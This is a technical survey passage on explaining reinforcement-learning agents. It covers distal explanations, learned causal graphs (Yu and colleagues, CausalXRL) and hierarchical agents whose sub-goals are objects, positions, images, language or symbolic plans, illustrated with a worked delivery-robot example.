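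## Learning the causal graph and explaining longer chains of actions

Someone has to draw an action influence model's causal graph in advance, and the model's explanations don't cover later actions. They connect charging to the number of deliveries, but leave out what the robot will do once it has charged. Causal discovery learns the graph's arrows from the agent's own experience, and distal explanations add the later action.

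### Explaining an action by what it enables

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* begins with a study of how people explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty people watched an agent play StarCraft II, predicted its moves and wrote 240 explanations. These mostly referred to the agent's actions and features of the game. The third most common element was time, usually a future action that depended on the present one. For example, one person wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers.

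Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm enables a slip the next day by leaving water that freezes on the pavement, and the slip causes an accident. A distal explanation names the middle action, B, which the paper calls the distal action. When the delivery robot charges, the distal action is the delivery that charging makes possible.

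The method still needs a hand-drawn causal graph, but it adds two learned models. The decision tree from the previous section imitates the agent's policy, and a recurrent neural network predicts the distal action from a sequence of past states and actions. The explanation includes the distal action only if it lies on the causal chain of the current action.

Suppose the robot's decision tree chooses charging when the battery is below 35% and the corridor is dark. To answer "Why charge?", the program keeps only the variables tested by the tree that are also on the causal chain from charging to the reward. Only the battery is on that chain, so the explanation leaves out the light. To answer "Why not deliver?", the program moves a value just past the tree's threshold, here the battery level from 30% to 35.01%, and checks whether the tree now chooses delivering. The explanation might be that the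 battery is below 35%, so the robot charges to enable a delivery, and its goal is to complete more deliveries.

The filter makes explanations shorter and more sensible, but it can remove the real reason. If the robot had learned to charge whenever the corridor was dark, an engineer would want to know, but the program would leave this out because the causal graph doesn't include light.

The tree has no more leaves than the agent has actions, so that people can read it. In six benchmark tasks, this limit reduced the tree's accuracy in predicting the agent's next action by at most 3.8 percentage points. These tests did not check whether the recurrent network predicted the right distal action.

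The 90-person study described in the previous section also tested distal explanations. For each combination of scenario and explanation, 30 people answered four questions, giving 120 answers. The table compares distal explanations with the causal explanations from an action influence model.

| Scenario | Correct with distal explanations | Correct with causal explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
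| Fighting an enemy | 60% | 53% | .297 |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 80% | 71% | .095 |
| Building together with the agent | 81% | 50% | < .001 |

People with distal explanations did significantly better than people with no explanation in all three scenarios. They did significantly better than people with causal explanations only in the building scenario, where participants were helping the agent. In that scenario, 42% gave distal explanations the top mark for understanding, compared with 19% for causal explanations. In the rescue scenario, the two were rated about equally.

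The paper leaves the reason for this difference to further research. Perhaps a helper needs to know what the agent's action makes possible, which is what a distal explanation adds. If so, the result may not carry over to people who only watch an agent.

### Finding the arrows by testing for independence

Yu and colleagues remove the need for a hand-drawn graph. Their causal world model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and a program decides which current variables each prediction may use. The program tests every possible arrow from a current variable *u* to a next-step variable *v*. It draws the arrow if *u* still helps to predict *v* when all the other current variables and the action are known:

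P(v | u, everything else) ≠ P(v | everything else)

Suppose the delivery robot starts each morning with a full battery and drains it during the day. The time of day and the battery level are then strongly correlated. But given the current battery level and the action, the time doesn't help predict the next battery level, so the program draws no arrow from time to battery.

Yu and colleagues prove that this rule finds the correct graph under two main assumptions. The next-step variables must be independent of each other given the current state and action, and effects must not cancel out in a way that hides a real influence. In practice, the program also has to test for dependence using limited data and a threshold. A stricter threshold gives fewer arrows, which makes the graph easier to read but the predictions less accurate.

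The program could learn a separate graph for each action, but this would split the data into small portions and would be impossible for continuous actions such as engine thrust. Yu and colleagues instead learn one graph for all actions and use attention to work out which arrows matter for a particular action. Each next-step variable has its own network, which gives current variable *i* the weight

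w_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ_m exp(k_m · q))

Here *q* is a list of numbers computed from the action, and k_i is a learned list for variable *i*. The sum covers the current variables with an arrow to the one being predicted. The action receives the remaining weight.

The robot's next battery level might depend on its current level and on the weight of its load. If the scores k · q for delivering are 1 for both variables, each gets a weight of 0.42. If the scores for charging are 1 for the battery and −3 for the load, the weights are 0.72 and 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.1, the arrow from load to battery exists when the robot delivers but not when it charges. This produces an action influence model without anyone having to draw the graph by hand.

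To test this, Yu and colleagues built a small artificial environment with known causes and deliberately misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3% of the causal dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for attention without the independence tests.

Attention alone can produce absurd explanations. In Build-Marine, a task adapted from StarCraft II, the agent has to produce as many marines (soldiers) as possible in 15 minutes. Without the tests, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of supply depots, so the explanation would be that the agent has four depots because the game time is 140. The agent always built more depots as the game went on, which made game time a good predictor of the number of depots even though it didn't cause it.

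### Following a chain through several steps

To explain an action, the program uses the model and the agent's policy to simulate the most likely next few steps. It then joins the graphs for these steps and highlights every path from the action to a reward.

In one Build-Marine example, the agent builds supply depots. The model's explanation traces these changes:

| Time | Change |
|---|---|
| At once | Supply depots rise from 7 to 11, and money falls from 505 to 330 |
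| After two steps | Barracks rise from 1 to 3 |
| After three steps | Barracks rise from 3 to 6 |
| After four steps | Marines rise from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6 |

A distal explanation identifies one later action, whereas this chain also shows when each change should happen and how large it should be. An engineer can compare this forecast with what the agent does next.

But the chain doesn't show how much of the reward depends on the first action. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent builds depots so that it is allowed to build barracks and has enough supplies for marines. The game requires only one depot before a player can build barracks, and the agent already had seven, so the first reason can't explain this choice. The second may still be right. To check, an engineer would have to simulate a different first action and count the marines. The method allows this kind of simulation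 for "why not" questions.

### When an arrow is missing

The graph for Build-Marine has no arrow from workers to money. An experienced player would expect one, because workers collect the minerals that pay for everything else. Yu and colleagues think the arrow is missing because the agent did not try building more workers often enough during training to reveal the connection.

The theorem implies that the correct graph is the same whichever policy collects the data. But if the policy hardly varies the number of workers, the tests have almost no variation from which to detect its effects. A missing arrow can therefore mean either that one variable has no effect on another or that the agent's experience contains too little evidence of the effect, and the graph looks the same in both cases.

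The gap is useful to an engineer who knows the game, because it shows that the agent has neglected workers and suggests giving it more practice with them. But it would mislead someone who is using the graph to learn how the game works. A missing arrow is more dangerous with the delivery robot. If the robot has always charged at 30%, it has never run flat, so its data contain no example of a low battery causing stranding. The graph would have no arrow from battery to stranding, and an engineer who believed it might let the robot set out with 5% charge. Before trusting a missing arrow, the engineer should check how widely the variable ranged in the data, and in a simulator could drain the battery on purpose.

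Yu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from one missing arrow than their data support. For an agent that lands a spacecraft, the tests found nothing that causes the craft to come to rest. They reasonably infer that the data contained too few opportunities to reveal the causes, but they also infer that resting is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. The agent had finished training before they collected these data. Since the task rewards coming to rest, the agent could have learned to value it from landings during training, even though the later data include few.

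### A readable model that helps to train the agent

In the spacecraft example, the researchers fitted the model to an agent that had already been trained. In Build-Marine, the model also helped produce the policy. The agent collected real experience, the program updated the graph and the equations, and PPO then trained the policy on experience simulated by the model.

In four tasks, agents trained with this model performed about as well as agents trained with ordinary dense models, in which every variable can affect every other. Limiting each prediction to a few causes therefore did not make the model too inaccurate for training agents in these tasks. Compared with an agent that had no model, they learned faster in Cart Pole and the discrete-action version of Lunar Lander, and they reached higher rewards in Build-Marine. In the continuous version of Lunar Lander, final rewards were similar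 but training was more stable.

Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful when the same model trains the agent and explains it. They have a point, because an error in the model can shape the policy. If the causal graph has no arrow from workers to money, simulated workers never raise the agent's income, so training gives the agent little reason to build them. The agent then gathers even less evidence about workers, and the arrow may stay missing. The explanation and the behaviour would reflect the same error. But the finished policy is still a neural network that chooses actions without using the model, and it may respond to a variable for reasons that don't appear in any causal chain.

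The method also depends on someone choosing the variables. The StarCraft II interface supplies hundreds, too many for the independence tests, so the researchers reduced them to six.

### CausalXRL and graphs of strategy

Zhang and colleagues replace independence tests with estimates of how strongly one variable affects another. Their system, CausalXRL, takes every ordered pair of variables and fits a model that predicts the change in the second from the first and all the others. It then compares two predictions that differ only in the first variable:

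effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Here 0 is the variable's average, 1 is one standard deviation above it, and *x* contains the remaining variables. If the predicted change in the robot's battery is −8 points with an average load and −12 with a load one standard deviation heavier, the effect of the load is −4. CausalXRL draws an arrow if the middle 95% of its estimates of the effect are all above zero or all below it. Learning the graph for a task with 14 variables took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two methods based on independence tests.

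These effects are causal only if the list contains every variable that influences both members of a pair. In MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, experts chose the variables, which are mainly counts of each side's units and buildings. The counts leave out where the units are, so the assumption that the list is complete is strong.

Which arrows appear in the graph also depends on the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues compared the graphs they got by requiring 90%, 95% and 99% of the estimates to agree. Raising the cut-off from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including the one from the red player's barracks to its heavy units, although barracks are the only building that can produce them. Raising it to 99% removed three more. Two of these formed a loop in which the blue player's heavy and ranged units each reduced the other. The researchers had interpreted this loop as a trade-off in production.

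To measure fidelity, they used the graphs to predict the actions of trained agents.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL was more accurate than a decision tree in every environment except Cart Pole, but this supports the graphs less than it seems to. The test included only situations in which the graph contained a cause for the action, and the predictions also used variables that the graph did not mark as causes. Each prediction summed the outputs of many trees, which can be more accurate than a single tree even without causal structure.

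Eight experienced strategy game players then tried the system in MicroRTS. They predicted what would happen next, sometimes using a causal graph of the current situation and sometimes using the game's earlier states and SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graphs and four out of eight without them. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory, and at least one question suited the graphs unusually well. It asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a reader can find the answer by following an arrow in the graph.

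The players rated the graphs of single situations at 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent, and every average trust rating was at least 4. The loop between heavy and ranged units confused one player until the experimenter explained it. That player then accepted the trade-off as clear and valid, although the strictest cut-off removes the arrows behind it.

### Starting from images

All of these methods begin with named variables, but an agent that sees only images first has to find the things that the causal graph will connect. *Causal Process Models* (2025) uses a neural network to extract objects from an image, then builds a causal graph between them as events unfold, using reinforcement learning to choose how to construct it. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) also divides each observation into objects,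 and its model predicts how they will change and interact. Nishimoto and Matsubara report that their agent learned from less experience and scored higher than leading alternatives on tasks with many objects.

Learned objects have no names, and the same images can fit both the true variables and mixtures of them, as with the robot's battery level and distance in the section on state representations. A graph that connects the mixtures could predict the future perfectly but explain nothing to an engineer. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) connects the problem of learning the variables with that of learning the graph. It examines when data can determine both, and how much ambiguity remains.

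Another solution is to choose the variables in advance and have the model learn everything else from large amounts of data. *CausalWM* (2026) takes this approach with a model for robots and other embodied agents, trained on 20,000 hours of data, that predicts the future by reasoning through intermediate variables. The paper leaves discovering these variables from data to future work.

### Whether the model takes part in the decision

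A learned graph can be accurate but explain little about why an agent acted. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports that explanations from its learned causal model varied 82% less between similar states than random explanations did, but almost any systematic method would be more consistent than random explanations. The explanations also measure how strongly each variable affects the next state, which may differ from how strongly it affects the agent's choice.

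What an explanation can establish depends on how the agent uses the causal model. Suppose an engineer deletes the arrow from the robot's battery to its future deliveries.

| Use of the causal model | Example | Effect of deleting the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Only to explain | CausalXRL and the spacecraft example | The explanation changes, but the robot acts as before |
| To train the policy | Build-Marine | The robot acts as before until it is trained again |
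| To choose each action | A robot that plans with its model | The robot may choose differently at once |

Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent comes closest to the last row, because its policy and value networks are also designed to account for causes. But the model's predictions still affect the action only through those networks.

A robot that planned with its causal model would simulate both actions, predict four deliveries if it charges and one if it delivers now, and so choose to charge. It would use the chain from battery to deliveries to choose its action, so an explanation based on that chain would be faithful even where the model was wrong. For example, if the model had no arrow from battery to stranding, the robot might set out with an almost empty battery, and its explanation would correctly show that it had predicted no risk.

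## Sub-goals set by a high-level policy

A distal explanation predicts what an agent will do later, but the agent doesn't use that prediction to act. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent picks an intermediate target, called a sub-goal, and acts to reach it. At the junction, the delivery robot might pick the sub-goal "be at the charger with 80% battery". Until now, charging and delivering were the robot's two actions, but here they are sub-goals. Its actions are now single steps, such as driving forward a metre or staying on the dock.

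### Two policies with different rewards

*Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, a paper from 2024, describes the usual arrangement. Every *k* steps, a high-level policy reads the state *s* and outputs a sub-goal *g*. At each step in between, a low-level policy chooses an action *a* from the state and the current sub-goal:

g ~ π_high(g | s),  a ~ π_low(a | s, g)

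The high level receives the task's reward, summed over the *k* steps. The low level receives an intrinsic reward, which the agent's program computes, for approaching or reaching the sub-goal. In *MGHRL* (2019), a method for simulated robots, this reward is 0 when the robot's gripper is close enough to the sub-goal and −1 otherwise, whether or not the robot completes the task.

Suppose the delivery robot has ten steps for each sub-goal. It drives for six steps, which drains its battery from 30% to 24%, then charges by 14 points a step for four steps and reaches 80%. The low level receives a reward of −1 for each of the first nine steps and 0 for the last. If each step gives a task reward of −0.12 and the best next sub-goal has a value of 6.0, the high level's Q-value for the charger is −1.2 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 4.2.

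This calculation discounts once per sub-goal instead of once per step. A reward 100 steps away is ten high-level decisions away, so it keeps 35% of its value at γ = 0.9, compared with less than 0.003% for an agent that discounts at every step. Hierarchies were developed mainly to make such distant rewards easier to learn from, and readability is often a by-product.

### Options

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes most hierarchical agents in terms of options. An option is a behaviour that lasts for several steps. It has a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. The robot's charging option might start wherever the charger is within range, drive to the dock, and stop with probability 1 once the battery reaches 80%.

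An option can be identified by an index number, such as "option 3", which means nothing to a person, or by a sub-goal, which describes where the behaviour should end. Klissarov and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of hierarchies, because people can follow "reach the stairs" more easily than the forces at a robot's joints. They also warn that not all hierarchical algorithms produce interpretable behaviour, and that one large network can encode options without representing them explicitly. Their table of 15 families of methods covers exploration, transfer to new tasks and working out which decisions led to a reward, but has no column for interpretability.

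### Learning from missed sub-goals

Early in training, the low-level policy misses most of its sub-goals and learns little from a long series of −1 rewards. Hindsight relabelling replaces the intended goal in a stored attempt with the state the agent reached. If the robot aims for the charger and ends up at the lift, the program treats the trip as a successful attempt to reach the lift.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) does something similar for the high level, recording the lift as if the high level had chosen it as the sub-goal. The high level can then learn which sub-goals are useful before the low level can reach them reliably.

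A related problem is that the low level responds differently to the same sub-goal as it learns, so old records become misleading training data for the high level. Nachum and colleagues published an algorithm that addresses this, HIRO, in 2018. According to the 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, HIRO replaces the sub-goal in an old record with one that would make the current low level likely to repeat the recorded actions.

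Relabelled records contain sub-goals that the high-level policy never set, so an engineer who wants to explain a past decision needs a separate log of the original sub-goals.

### Objects as sub-goals

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) introduced h-DQN, an agent with two Deep Q-Networks. One picks an object on the screen as the sub-goal, and the other chooses actions until the player's character reaches that object or the episode ends.

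They tested h-DQN on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the character must climb down ladders and fetch a key to open a door. The key is worth 100 points and the door another 300. An ordinary DQN scored 0, and the best earlier system they cite averaged 4.16. h-DQN learned to score around 400 points per episode.

In one test run, the agent chose the key, but the character hit a skull on the way and died. The agent then chose a ladder, the key and the door, and reached all three. A viewer could follow this plan without knowing anything about neural networks. It was readable because the researchers defined what counted as reaching a sub-goal and built an object detector to list the possible ones.

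### Dot-to-Dot: positions as sub-goals

In *Dot-to-Dot*, Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) developed a two-level agent for robots that handle objects, aiming to make its decisions understandable to a human operator. Each sub-goal is the next position or orientation the object should reach, so the program can draw the sub-goal in the scene.

At first, the high level sets each sub-goal by adding random noise to the object's current position, without using the final goal. This keeps the sub-goals close, which makes them easier for the low level to learn. The agent moves on to the next sub-goal whether or not it reaches the current one, and the last sub-goal is always the final goal. Both levels learn with hindsight relabelling, and a trained network gradually takes over choosing the sub-goals.

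Beyret and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In FetchPush, a robot arm with a closed gripper pushes a block across a table. In FetchPickAndPlace, the arm can also lift the block. In HandManipulateBlock, a robot hand with 24 joints turns a block to a given orientation.

Dot-to-Dot plots success rates over five training runs for the two arm tasks. Its hierarchical agent learned slightly more slowly than a single-level agent with hindsight relabelling on FetchPush, and slightly faster on FetchPickAndPlace. An agent without relabelling did not learn either task in the time allowed. The hierarchy therefore made little difference to performance, and its main contribution was the visible sub-goal.

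When given one intermediate sub-goal per episode, the trained agent placed it about halfway between the block and the final goal. On FetchPush it put the sub-goal on the tabletop, although nothing in the program prevented it from choosing a point in the air or inside the table. In the hand task, the low-level policy ran out of time before reaching a sub-goal, but it had turned the block closer to the right orientation and went on to reach the final goal.

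The researchers also drew heat maps of the high-level policy's Q-values for possible sub-goals across the table, with the block and the final goal in opposite corners. After one round of training, the values were nearly equal, but slightly higher near the final goal. After full training, they differed much more and were highest around the middle of the table.

Beyret and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a notion of distance that accounted for friction and the physics of pushing. The maps support the claim about distance, but an agent that preferred the midpoint without any knowledge of friction would produce the same maps. Changing the table's friction and redrawing the map would be a better test. The maps cover only one arrangement of block and goal, and the researchers did not test whether the maps helped operators understand the robot.

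### From state changes to decoded images

In HIRO, a sub-goal is a desired change in the numbers that describe the state. Klissarov and colleagues give the low level's reward as

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

where s′ is the next state. If the state contains the robot's coordinates and battery level, the sub-goal might be "4 metres east, 1 metre north, 50 points more battery". That is readable, but a list of changes in joint angles would be much harder to picture. The formula also adds up unlike quantities. Unless designers rescale them, missing the battery target by ten points counts as much as missing the charger by ten metres.

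In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) let the agent learn the space in which it sets sub-goals. The high level outputs a direction in this space, and the low level earns more intrinsic reward the more closely the agent's movement matches that direction. If the agent's state moves by (3, 4) and the sub-goal points along (1, 0), the match, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is 3/5 = 0.6.

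The researchers trained the high level to output directions that lead to more reward. If they had trained both levels as one network, the sub-goals would have been internal signals with no particular meaning. The numbers in a sub-goal still mean nothing by themselves, so to interpret the directions in Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers looked for the later moment in the game that best matched each one. Some moments matched repeatedly, and these were useful waypoints in the room.

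*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, an agent whose sub-goals can be displayed as images. Director learns a model that compresses each camera image into 1,024 numbers and can reconstruct the image from them. Every eight steps, the high-level policy chooses a code of eight symbols, each with eight possible values, and a decoder turns the code into a target state for the low-level policy. The model can then turn that target into an image for people to inspect.

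In a maze, Director guided a four-legged robot by setting sub-goals that were images of a purple wall, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind it. Director learned to reach the goal in all four test mazes, whereas a similar agent without a hierarchy succeeded only in the smallest. To collect more wood and stone in Crafter, a survival game, Director set sub-goals in which the inventory display showed higher counts.

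An image can still leave out part of the sub-goal. Hafner and colleagues point out that a walking robot's target probably includes a high forward speed, which a single image can't show. The target also describes a complete state, including irrelevant details. If the delivery robot's sub-goal were an image of the charger with the gauge at 80% and a passer-by in the background, the image wouldn't show that the passer-by was irrelevant.

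| Agent | Sub-goal | What a person can read | What the low level earns reward for |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-DQN | An object | The object's name and place | The sub-goal |
| Dot-to-Dot | A position or orientation | A marker in the scene | The sub-goal |
| HIRO | A change in the state | Any number with a known meaning | The sub-goal |
| FeUdal Networks | A direction in a learned space | Later moments that match it | The sub-goal and the task |
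| Director | A point in a learned space | A decoded image | The sub-goal, and in one version also the task |

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also plans in a learned space, using a learned model to search for actions over several timescales instead of training a policy.

### Reward bars that depend on the sub-goal

The sub-goal can change how a reader should interpret a set of reward bars. When the robot turns left, a near-zero stranding bar is reassuring if the robot is heading for the charger, but suspicious if it is heading for a distant customer.

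*Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent that combines sub-goals with drQ, which learns a separate value for each type of reward. Its designers tested it in a simulated arena 12 metres wide, where it had to visit one place on the left and one on the right in either order. An obstacle mainly affected the route to the left. The reward had one component for navigation and one for staying clear of the obstacle. The high level chose a point on an 11 by 11 grid as the sub-goal, and the low level moved towards it in steps of 25 centimetres.

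For comparison, the designers trained a single-level drQ agent until both agents succeeded every time. From the centre of the arena, the single-level agent slightly preferred going east, and its obstacle values were small. When the designers changed the state to indicate that the agent had already visited the right-hand place, the obstacle values became noticeably larger. The bars alone don't show which route the agent expects to take.

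The two-level agent's route was clearer. When the sub-goal lay behind the obstacle, the agent preferred going south to avoid larger obstacle penalties. When the sub-goal was on the open side, it preferred going east, and the obstacle did not affect the choice. The agent expected a ten times larger obstacle penalty for going east when the sub-goal was behind the obstacle, although the step led to the same position in both cases. The designers therefore recommend showing the current sub-goal beside the bars.

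This demonstration used a few chosen situations and no human participants, so it shows that the bars can be ambiguous but not how much the sub-goal helps people. Some of the difference is also built in, because the navigation reward measures distance to the sub-goal. The designers also found a problem that a sub-goal doesn't solve, which is that the low level's value estimates kept changing substantially long after the success rate had approached 100%. The same successful agent could therefore have produced quite different bars at different points in training.

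### Why the high level chose this sub-goal

A sub-goal explains the low-level policy's actions, but the network that chose it is as hard to read as an ordinary agent's policy. Another experiment with h-DQN shows that a sub-goal can reveal little about its purpose. An agent starts in the second of six states in a row. It earns a reward of 1 if it visits the sixth state before ending in the first, and 0.01 if it ends in the first without visiting the sixth. Moves to the right fail half the time.

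Kulkarni and colleagues found that the agent learned to choose the fourth, fifth or sixth state as its sub-goal, and its average reward rose to about 0.13. Reaching the fourth state earns no reward in itself but brings the agent closer to the sixth. Someone who saw only the sub-goal "go to state 4" would not know why it is useful.

Dot-to-Dot's heat maps show which alternatives the high-level policy ranked lower, but not why. Splitting that policy's Q-values by type of reward would help explain the ranking. The designers of the two-level drQ agent describe how to do this, but in their experiment the high-level policy learned from an undivided reward.

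Muñoz and colleagues suggest explaining actions by their chance of success. Their program counts how often the agent took an action in a given state and how many of those times were part of a successful run. If the robot turned left at the junction 200 times and 150 of those runs succeeded, the estimate is 75%. They calculated these estimates for each sub-task and for the whole task in a game where a spaceship has to leave a corner full of black holes, fetch a shield and reach a wormhole. For the robot, such estimates could compare its chances of reaching the charger and the customer. However, the counts include failures from early training, so they can underestimate how often the finished agent succeeds. The researchers also fixed the order of the sub-tasks in the spaceship game, so the agent had no choice of sub-goal to explain.

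### Checking that the low level follows

A displayed sub-goal may have little influence on the low level. In FeUdal Networks, the low level also receives the task reward, so it can gain reward by ignoring the sub-goal. Hafner and colleagues trained one version of Director whose low level was rewarded only for reaching sub-goals, and another whose low level also received the task reward. The first learned a wide range of tasks, but the second performed better and closed the remaining gap to the single-level agent. Adding the task reward also makes the sub-goal a less certain guide to the low level's actions.

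A simple check is to measure how often the agent reaches each type of sub-goal. Kulkarni and colleagues tracked this for every object in Montezuma's Revenge and found that the agent learned to reach easy targets, such as the middle ladder, before the key. A low rate means that the sub-goal poorly predicts where the agent will end up, although the hand in Dot-to-Dot shows that a missed sub-goal can still guide behaviour. The rate also depends on how close the agent must get for a sub-goal to count as reached, so researchers should report that distance alongside the rate.

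Even if the low level reaches its sub-goals at a high rate, it might have gone to the same places anyway. Engineers can test this by changing the sub-goal while keeping the state the same. If they replace the charger with the customer's door and the robot still drives to the charger, the sub-goal did not direct it. In a similar test on the Atari game Seaquest, Vezhnevets and colleagues gave the low level random sub-goals, held each one constant, and found that the submarine concentrated in different areas depending on the sub-goal. They had also designed the network so that the low level could not ignore the sub-goal entirely, which guarantees some influence but not that the agent moves where the sub-goal points.

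### Hierarchies that collapse

Some agents are built with two levels but use only one. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two common failures in agents that learn options and the choice between them together. In one, a single option solves the whole task, so the high level has nothing to decide. In the other, the high level switches options at every step, so each option lasts only one action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a third failure, in which several options behave almost identically.

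The task reward alone does little to prevent this because, as Klissarov and colleagues note, single-step actions can always represent the best policy. One remedy is a deliberation cost, a small penalty for ending an option. If the penalty is 0.1, switching at each of the robot's ten steps would add up to a penalty of 1.0, while keeping one option throughout would incur only 0.1. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead presents a version of PPO that trains all levels together and is meant to keep the options from collapsing. Learning options from the task reward can also produce readable results. Klissarov and colleagues cite experiments in which options tended to end at bottlenecks, such as doorways, where a person might also divide the task.

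Engineers can detect collapse by counting how many options an agent uses, measuring how long each lasts, and comparing the agent's behavior under different options. Setting sub-goals at a fixed interval prevents switching at every step, but the sub-goals can still become uninformative. In the maze, Director set many intermediate sub-goals early in training and fewer later, as its low level learned to reach more distant targets. In another navigation task, its sub-goal was the animation that plays when the agent collects the reward. This sub-goal adds almost nothing to the task description, so an agent's sub-goals can become less informative as its low level improves.

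### The robot at the charger

At the junction, the screen shows "be at the charger with 80% battery". An engineer can then understand the robot's next ten steps, including why it passes the corridor that leads to the customer and why it stays on the dock for four steps instead of leaving at 50%. If changing the sub-goal makes the robot drive to the customer instead, the engineer also knows that the sub-goal directs its movements.

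The sub-goal doesn't explain why the high-level policy chose the charger. The policy's Q-values, 4.2 for the charger and 2.6 for the customer's door, don't explain it either. A robot that had learned to collect an oversized docking bonus could set the same sub-goal and make the same ten moves.

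## Sub-goals stated in language or logic

Someone who reads a sub-goal from a decoded image has to guess which details matter. A sub-goal such as "get the key" needs no decoding and leaves out the irrelevant details. Some hierarchical agents therefore pass words or logical symbols from the high level to the low level. More recent robots, built on language models, write a plan in ordinary sentences before they move.

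### From "Stack blue" to "put down"

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained an agent in Minecraft, a game in which players move and stack blocks. Each task has a two-word instruction that names a skill and a colour. The four skills are "Find" (walk up to a block), "Get" (pick it up), "Put" (put it down) and "Stack" (place it on another block of the same colour). With six colours, this makes 24 tasks. The agent has eight basic actions, such as "turn left" and "pick up".

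The agent learns the four skills in stages, and at each stage it gains a new policy on top of the old one. The new policy can use the old one only by giving it an instruction. It chooses what to do in this order:

1. A switch decides whether to reuse an old skill or act directly.
2. To reuse a skill, an instruction network picks a skill word and a colour word, and the old policy follows that instruction until it finishes.
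3. To act directly, another network picks one of the eight actions.

If *g* is the task, *g′* the instruction and *e* the switch, the policy at stage *k* is

π_k(a | s, g) = π_{k−1}(a | s, g′) if e = 0, and π_aug(a | s, g) if e = 1

Suppose the task is "Stack blue". The top policy first gives the instruction "Get blue", which a lower policy carries out by giving the instruction "Find blue" and taking a direct action. The top policy then gives the instruction "Find blue", which takes the agent to a second blue block, and finally "Put blue", which needs only the action "put down". A person can read the log of instructions as a plan, in outline or in detail.

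The agent also records how often each choice followed another in successful episodes and multiplies its probabilities by these frequencies. Suppose the agent has just finished "Get blue", and the instruction network gives "Find blue" and "Get blue" a probability of 0.5 each. If "Find blue" came next in 80% of past successes and "Get blue" in 10%, the products are 0.40 and 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, they become 0.89 and 0.11.

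A completed task earns a reward of 1, and an impossible instruction, such as to find a colour that isn't in the room, incurs a penalty of 0.5. At each stage the new policy first trains on the old tasks, where it learns to pass on instructions, and starts the new ones when its average reward exceeds 0.9.

The agent learned the "Find" and "Get" tasks within 22,000 episodes, when a single-level policy still had an average reward below 0.8. After training on all 24 tasks, it succeeded in 95.5% of "Stack" tasks, while the single-level policy had not learned the full set after four days. In the logs, the agent also adapted its plan, skipping "Find" when it was already facing the right block and repeating "Find" when the first attempt failed.

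### Sentences that describe a target

In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) used longer instructions in a simulation where the agent pushes objects around. One instruction might be to put a red ball in front of a blue cube. Many arrangements satisfy it, so the instruction describes a region of states, whereas a sub-goal made of coordinates specifies a single point.

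During training, a function Ψ checks whether an instruction *g* is true of a state. The low level earns a reward of 1 only at the step where the instruction becomes true:

r = 1 if Ψ(s, g) = 0 and Ψ(s′, g) = 1, otherwise 0

Given the instruction "be at the charger", the delivery robot would earn a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing for staying there. Jiang and colleagues also adapted hindsight relabelling to language. When the agent fails to follow an instruction, the program replaces that instruction with a sentence that correctly describes the result.

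Jiang and colleagues trained the low level separately, so several high-level policies can use it without retraining. They report that their agents learned to sort and rearrange objects and could follow instructions that differed systematically from those in training. Agents struggled when their sub-goals came from the same instructions but lacked the structure of language. If each instruction were an arbitrary code number, for example, the network's input would not show that two instructions both concern a red ball.

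### Plans made of symbols

In both of these agents, a neural network chooses the instructions, so a person can read the choice but not the reason for it. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *SDRL*, replaced this network with a planning program. It uses rules, written by an expert, that specify the conditions each sub-task needs and what it changes. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they defined six locations and 13 sub-tasks, such as going from the lower left ladder to the key. A perception program checks the screen for a sub-task's starting and ending conditions, and a Deep Q-Network learns the actions that lead from one to the other.

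The planner searches for a sequence of sub-tasks with a higher total value than the last plan:

quality(plan) = Σ ρ(s, g)

Here *s* is the situation described in symbols, *g* is the sub-task, and ρ is a value learned from experience. A sub-task that succeeds in fewer than 90% of its last 100 attempts gets a large penalty, so the planner tends to drop it.

For the delivery robot, the plan "charge, then deliver with 80% battery" might have a value of −0.8 for charging and 5.0 for delivering, for a total of 4.2, while the plan "deliver with 30% battery" might have a value of 2.6. An engineer can see that the first plan has the higher total because delivering with a fuller battery is worth much more. Each value is still a single number, so it doesn't show how much of the 5.0 comes from avoiding stranding.

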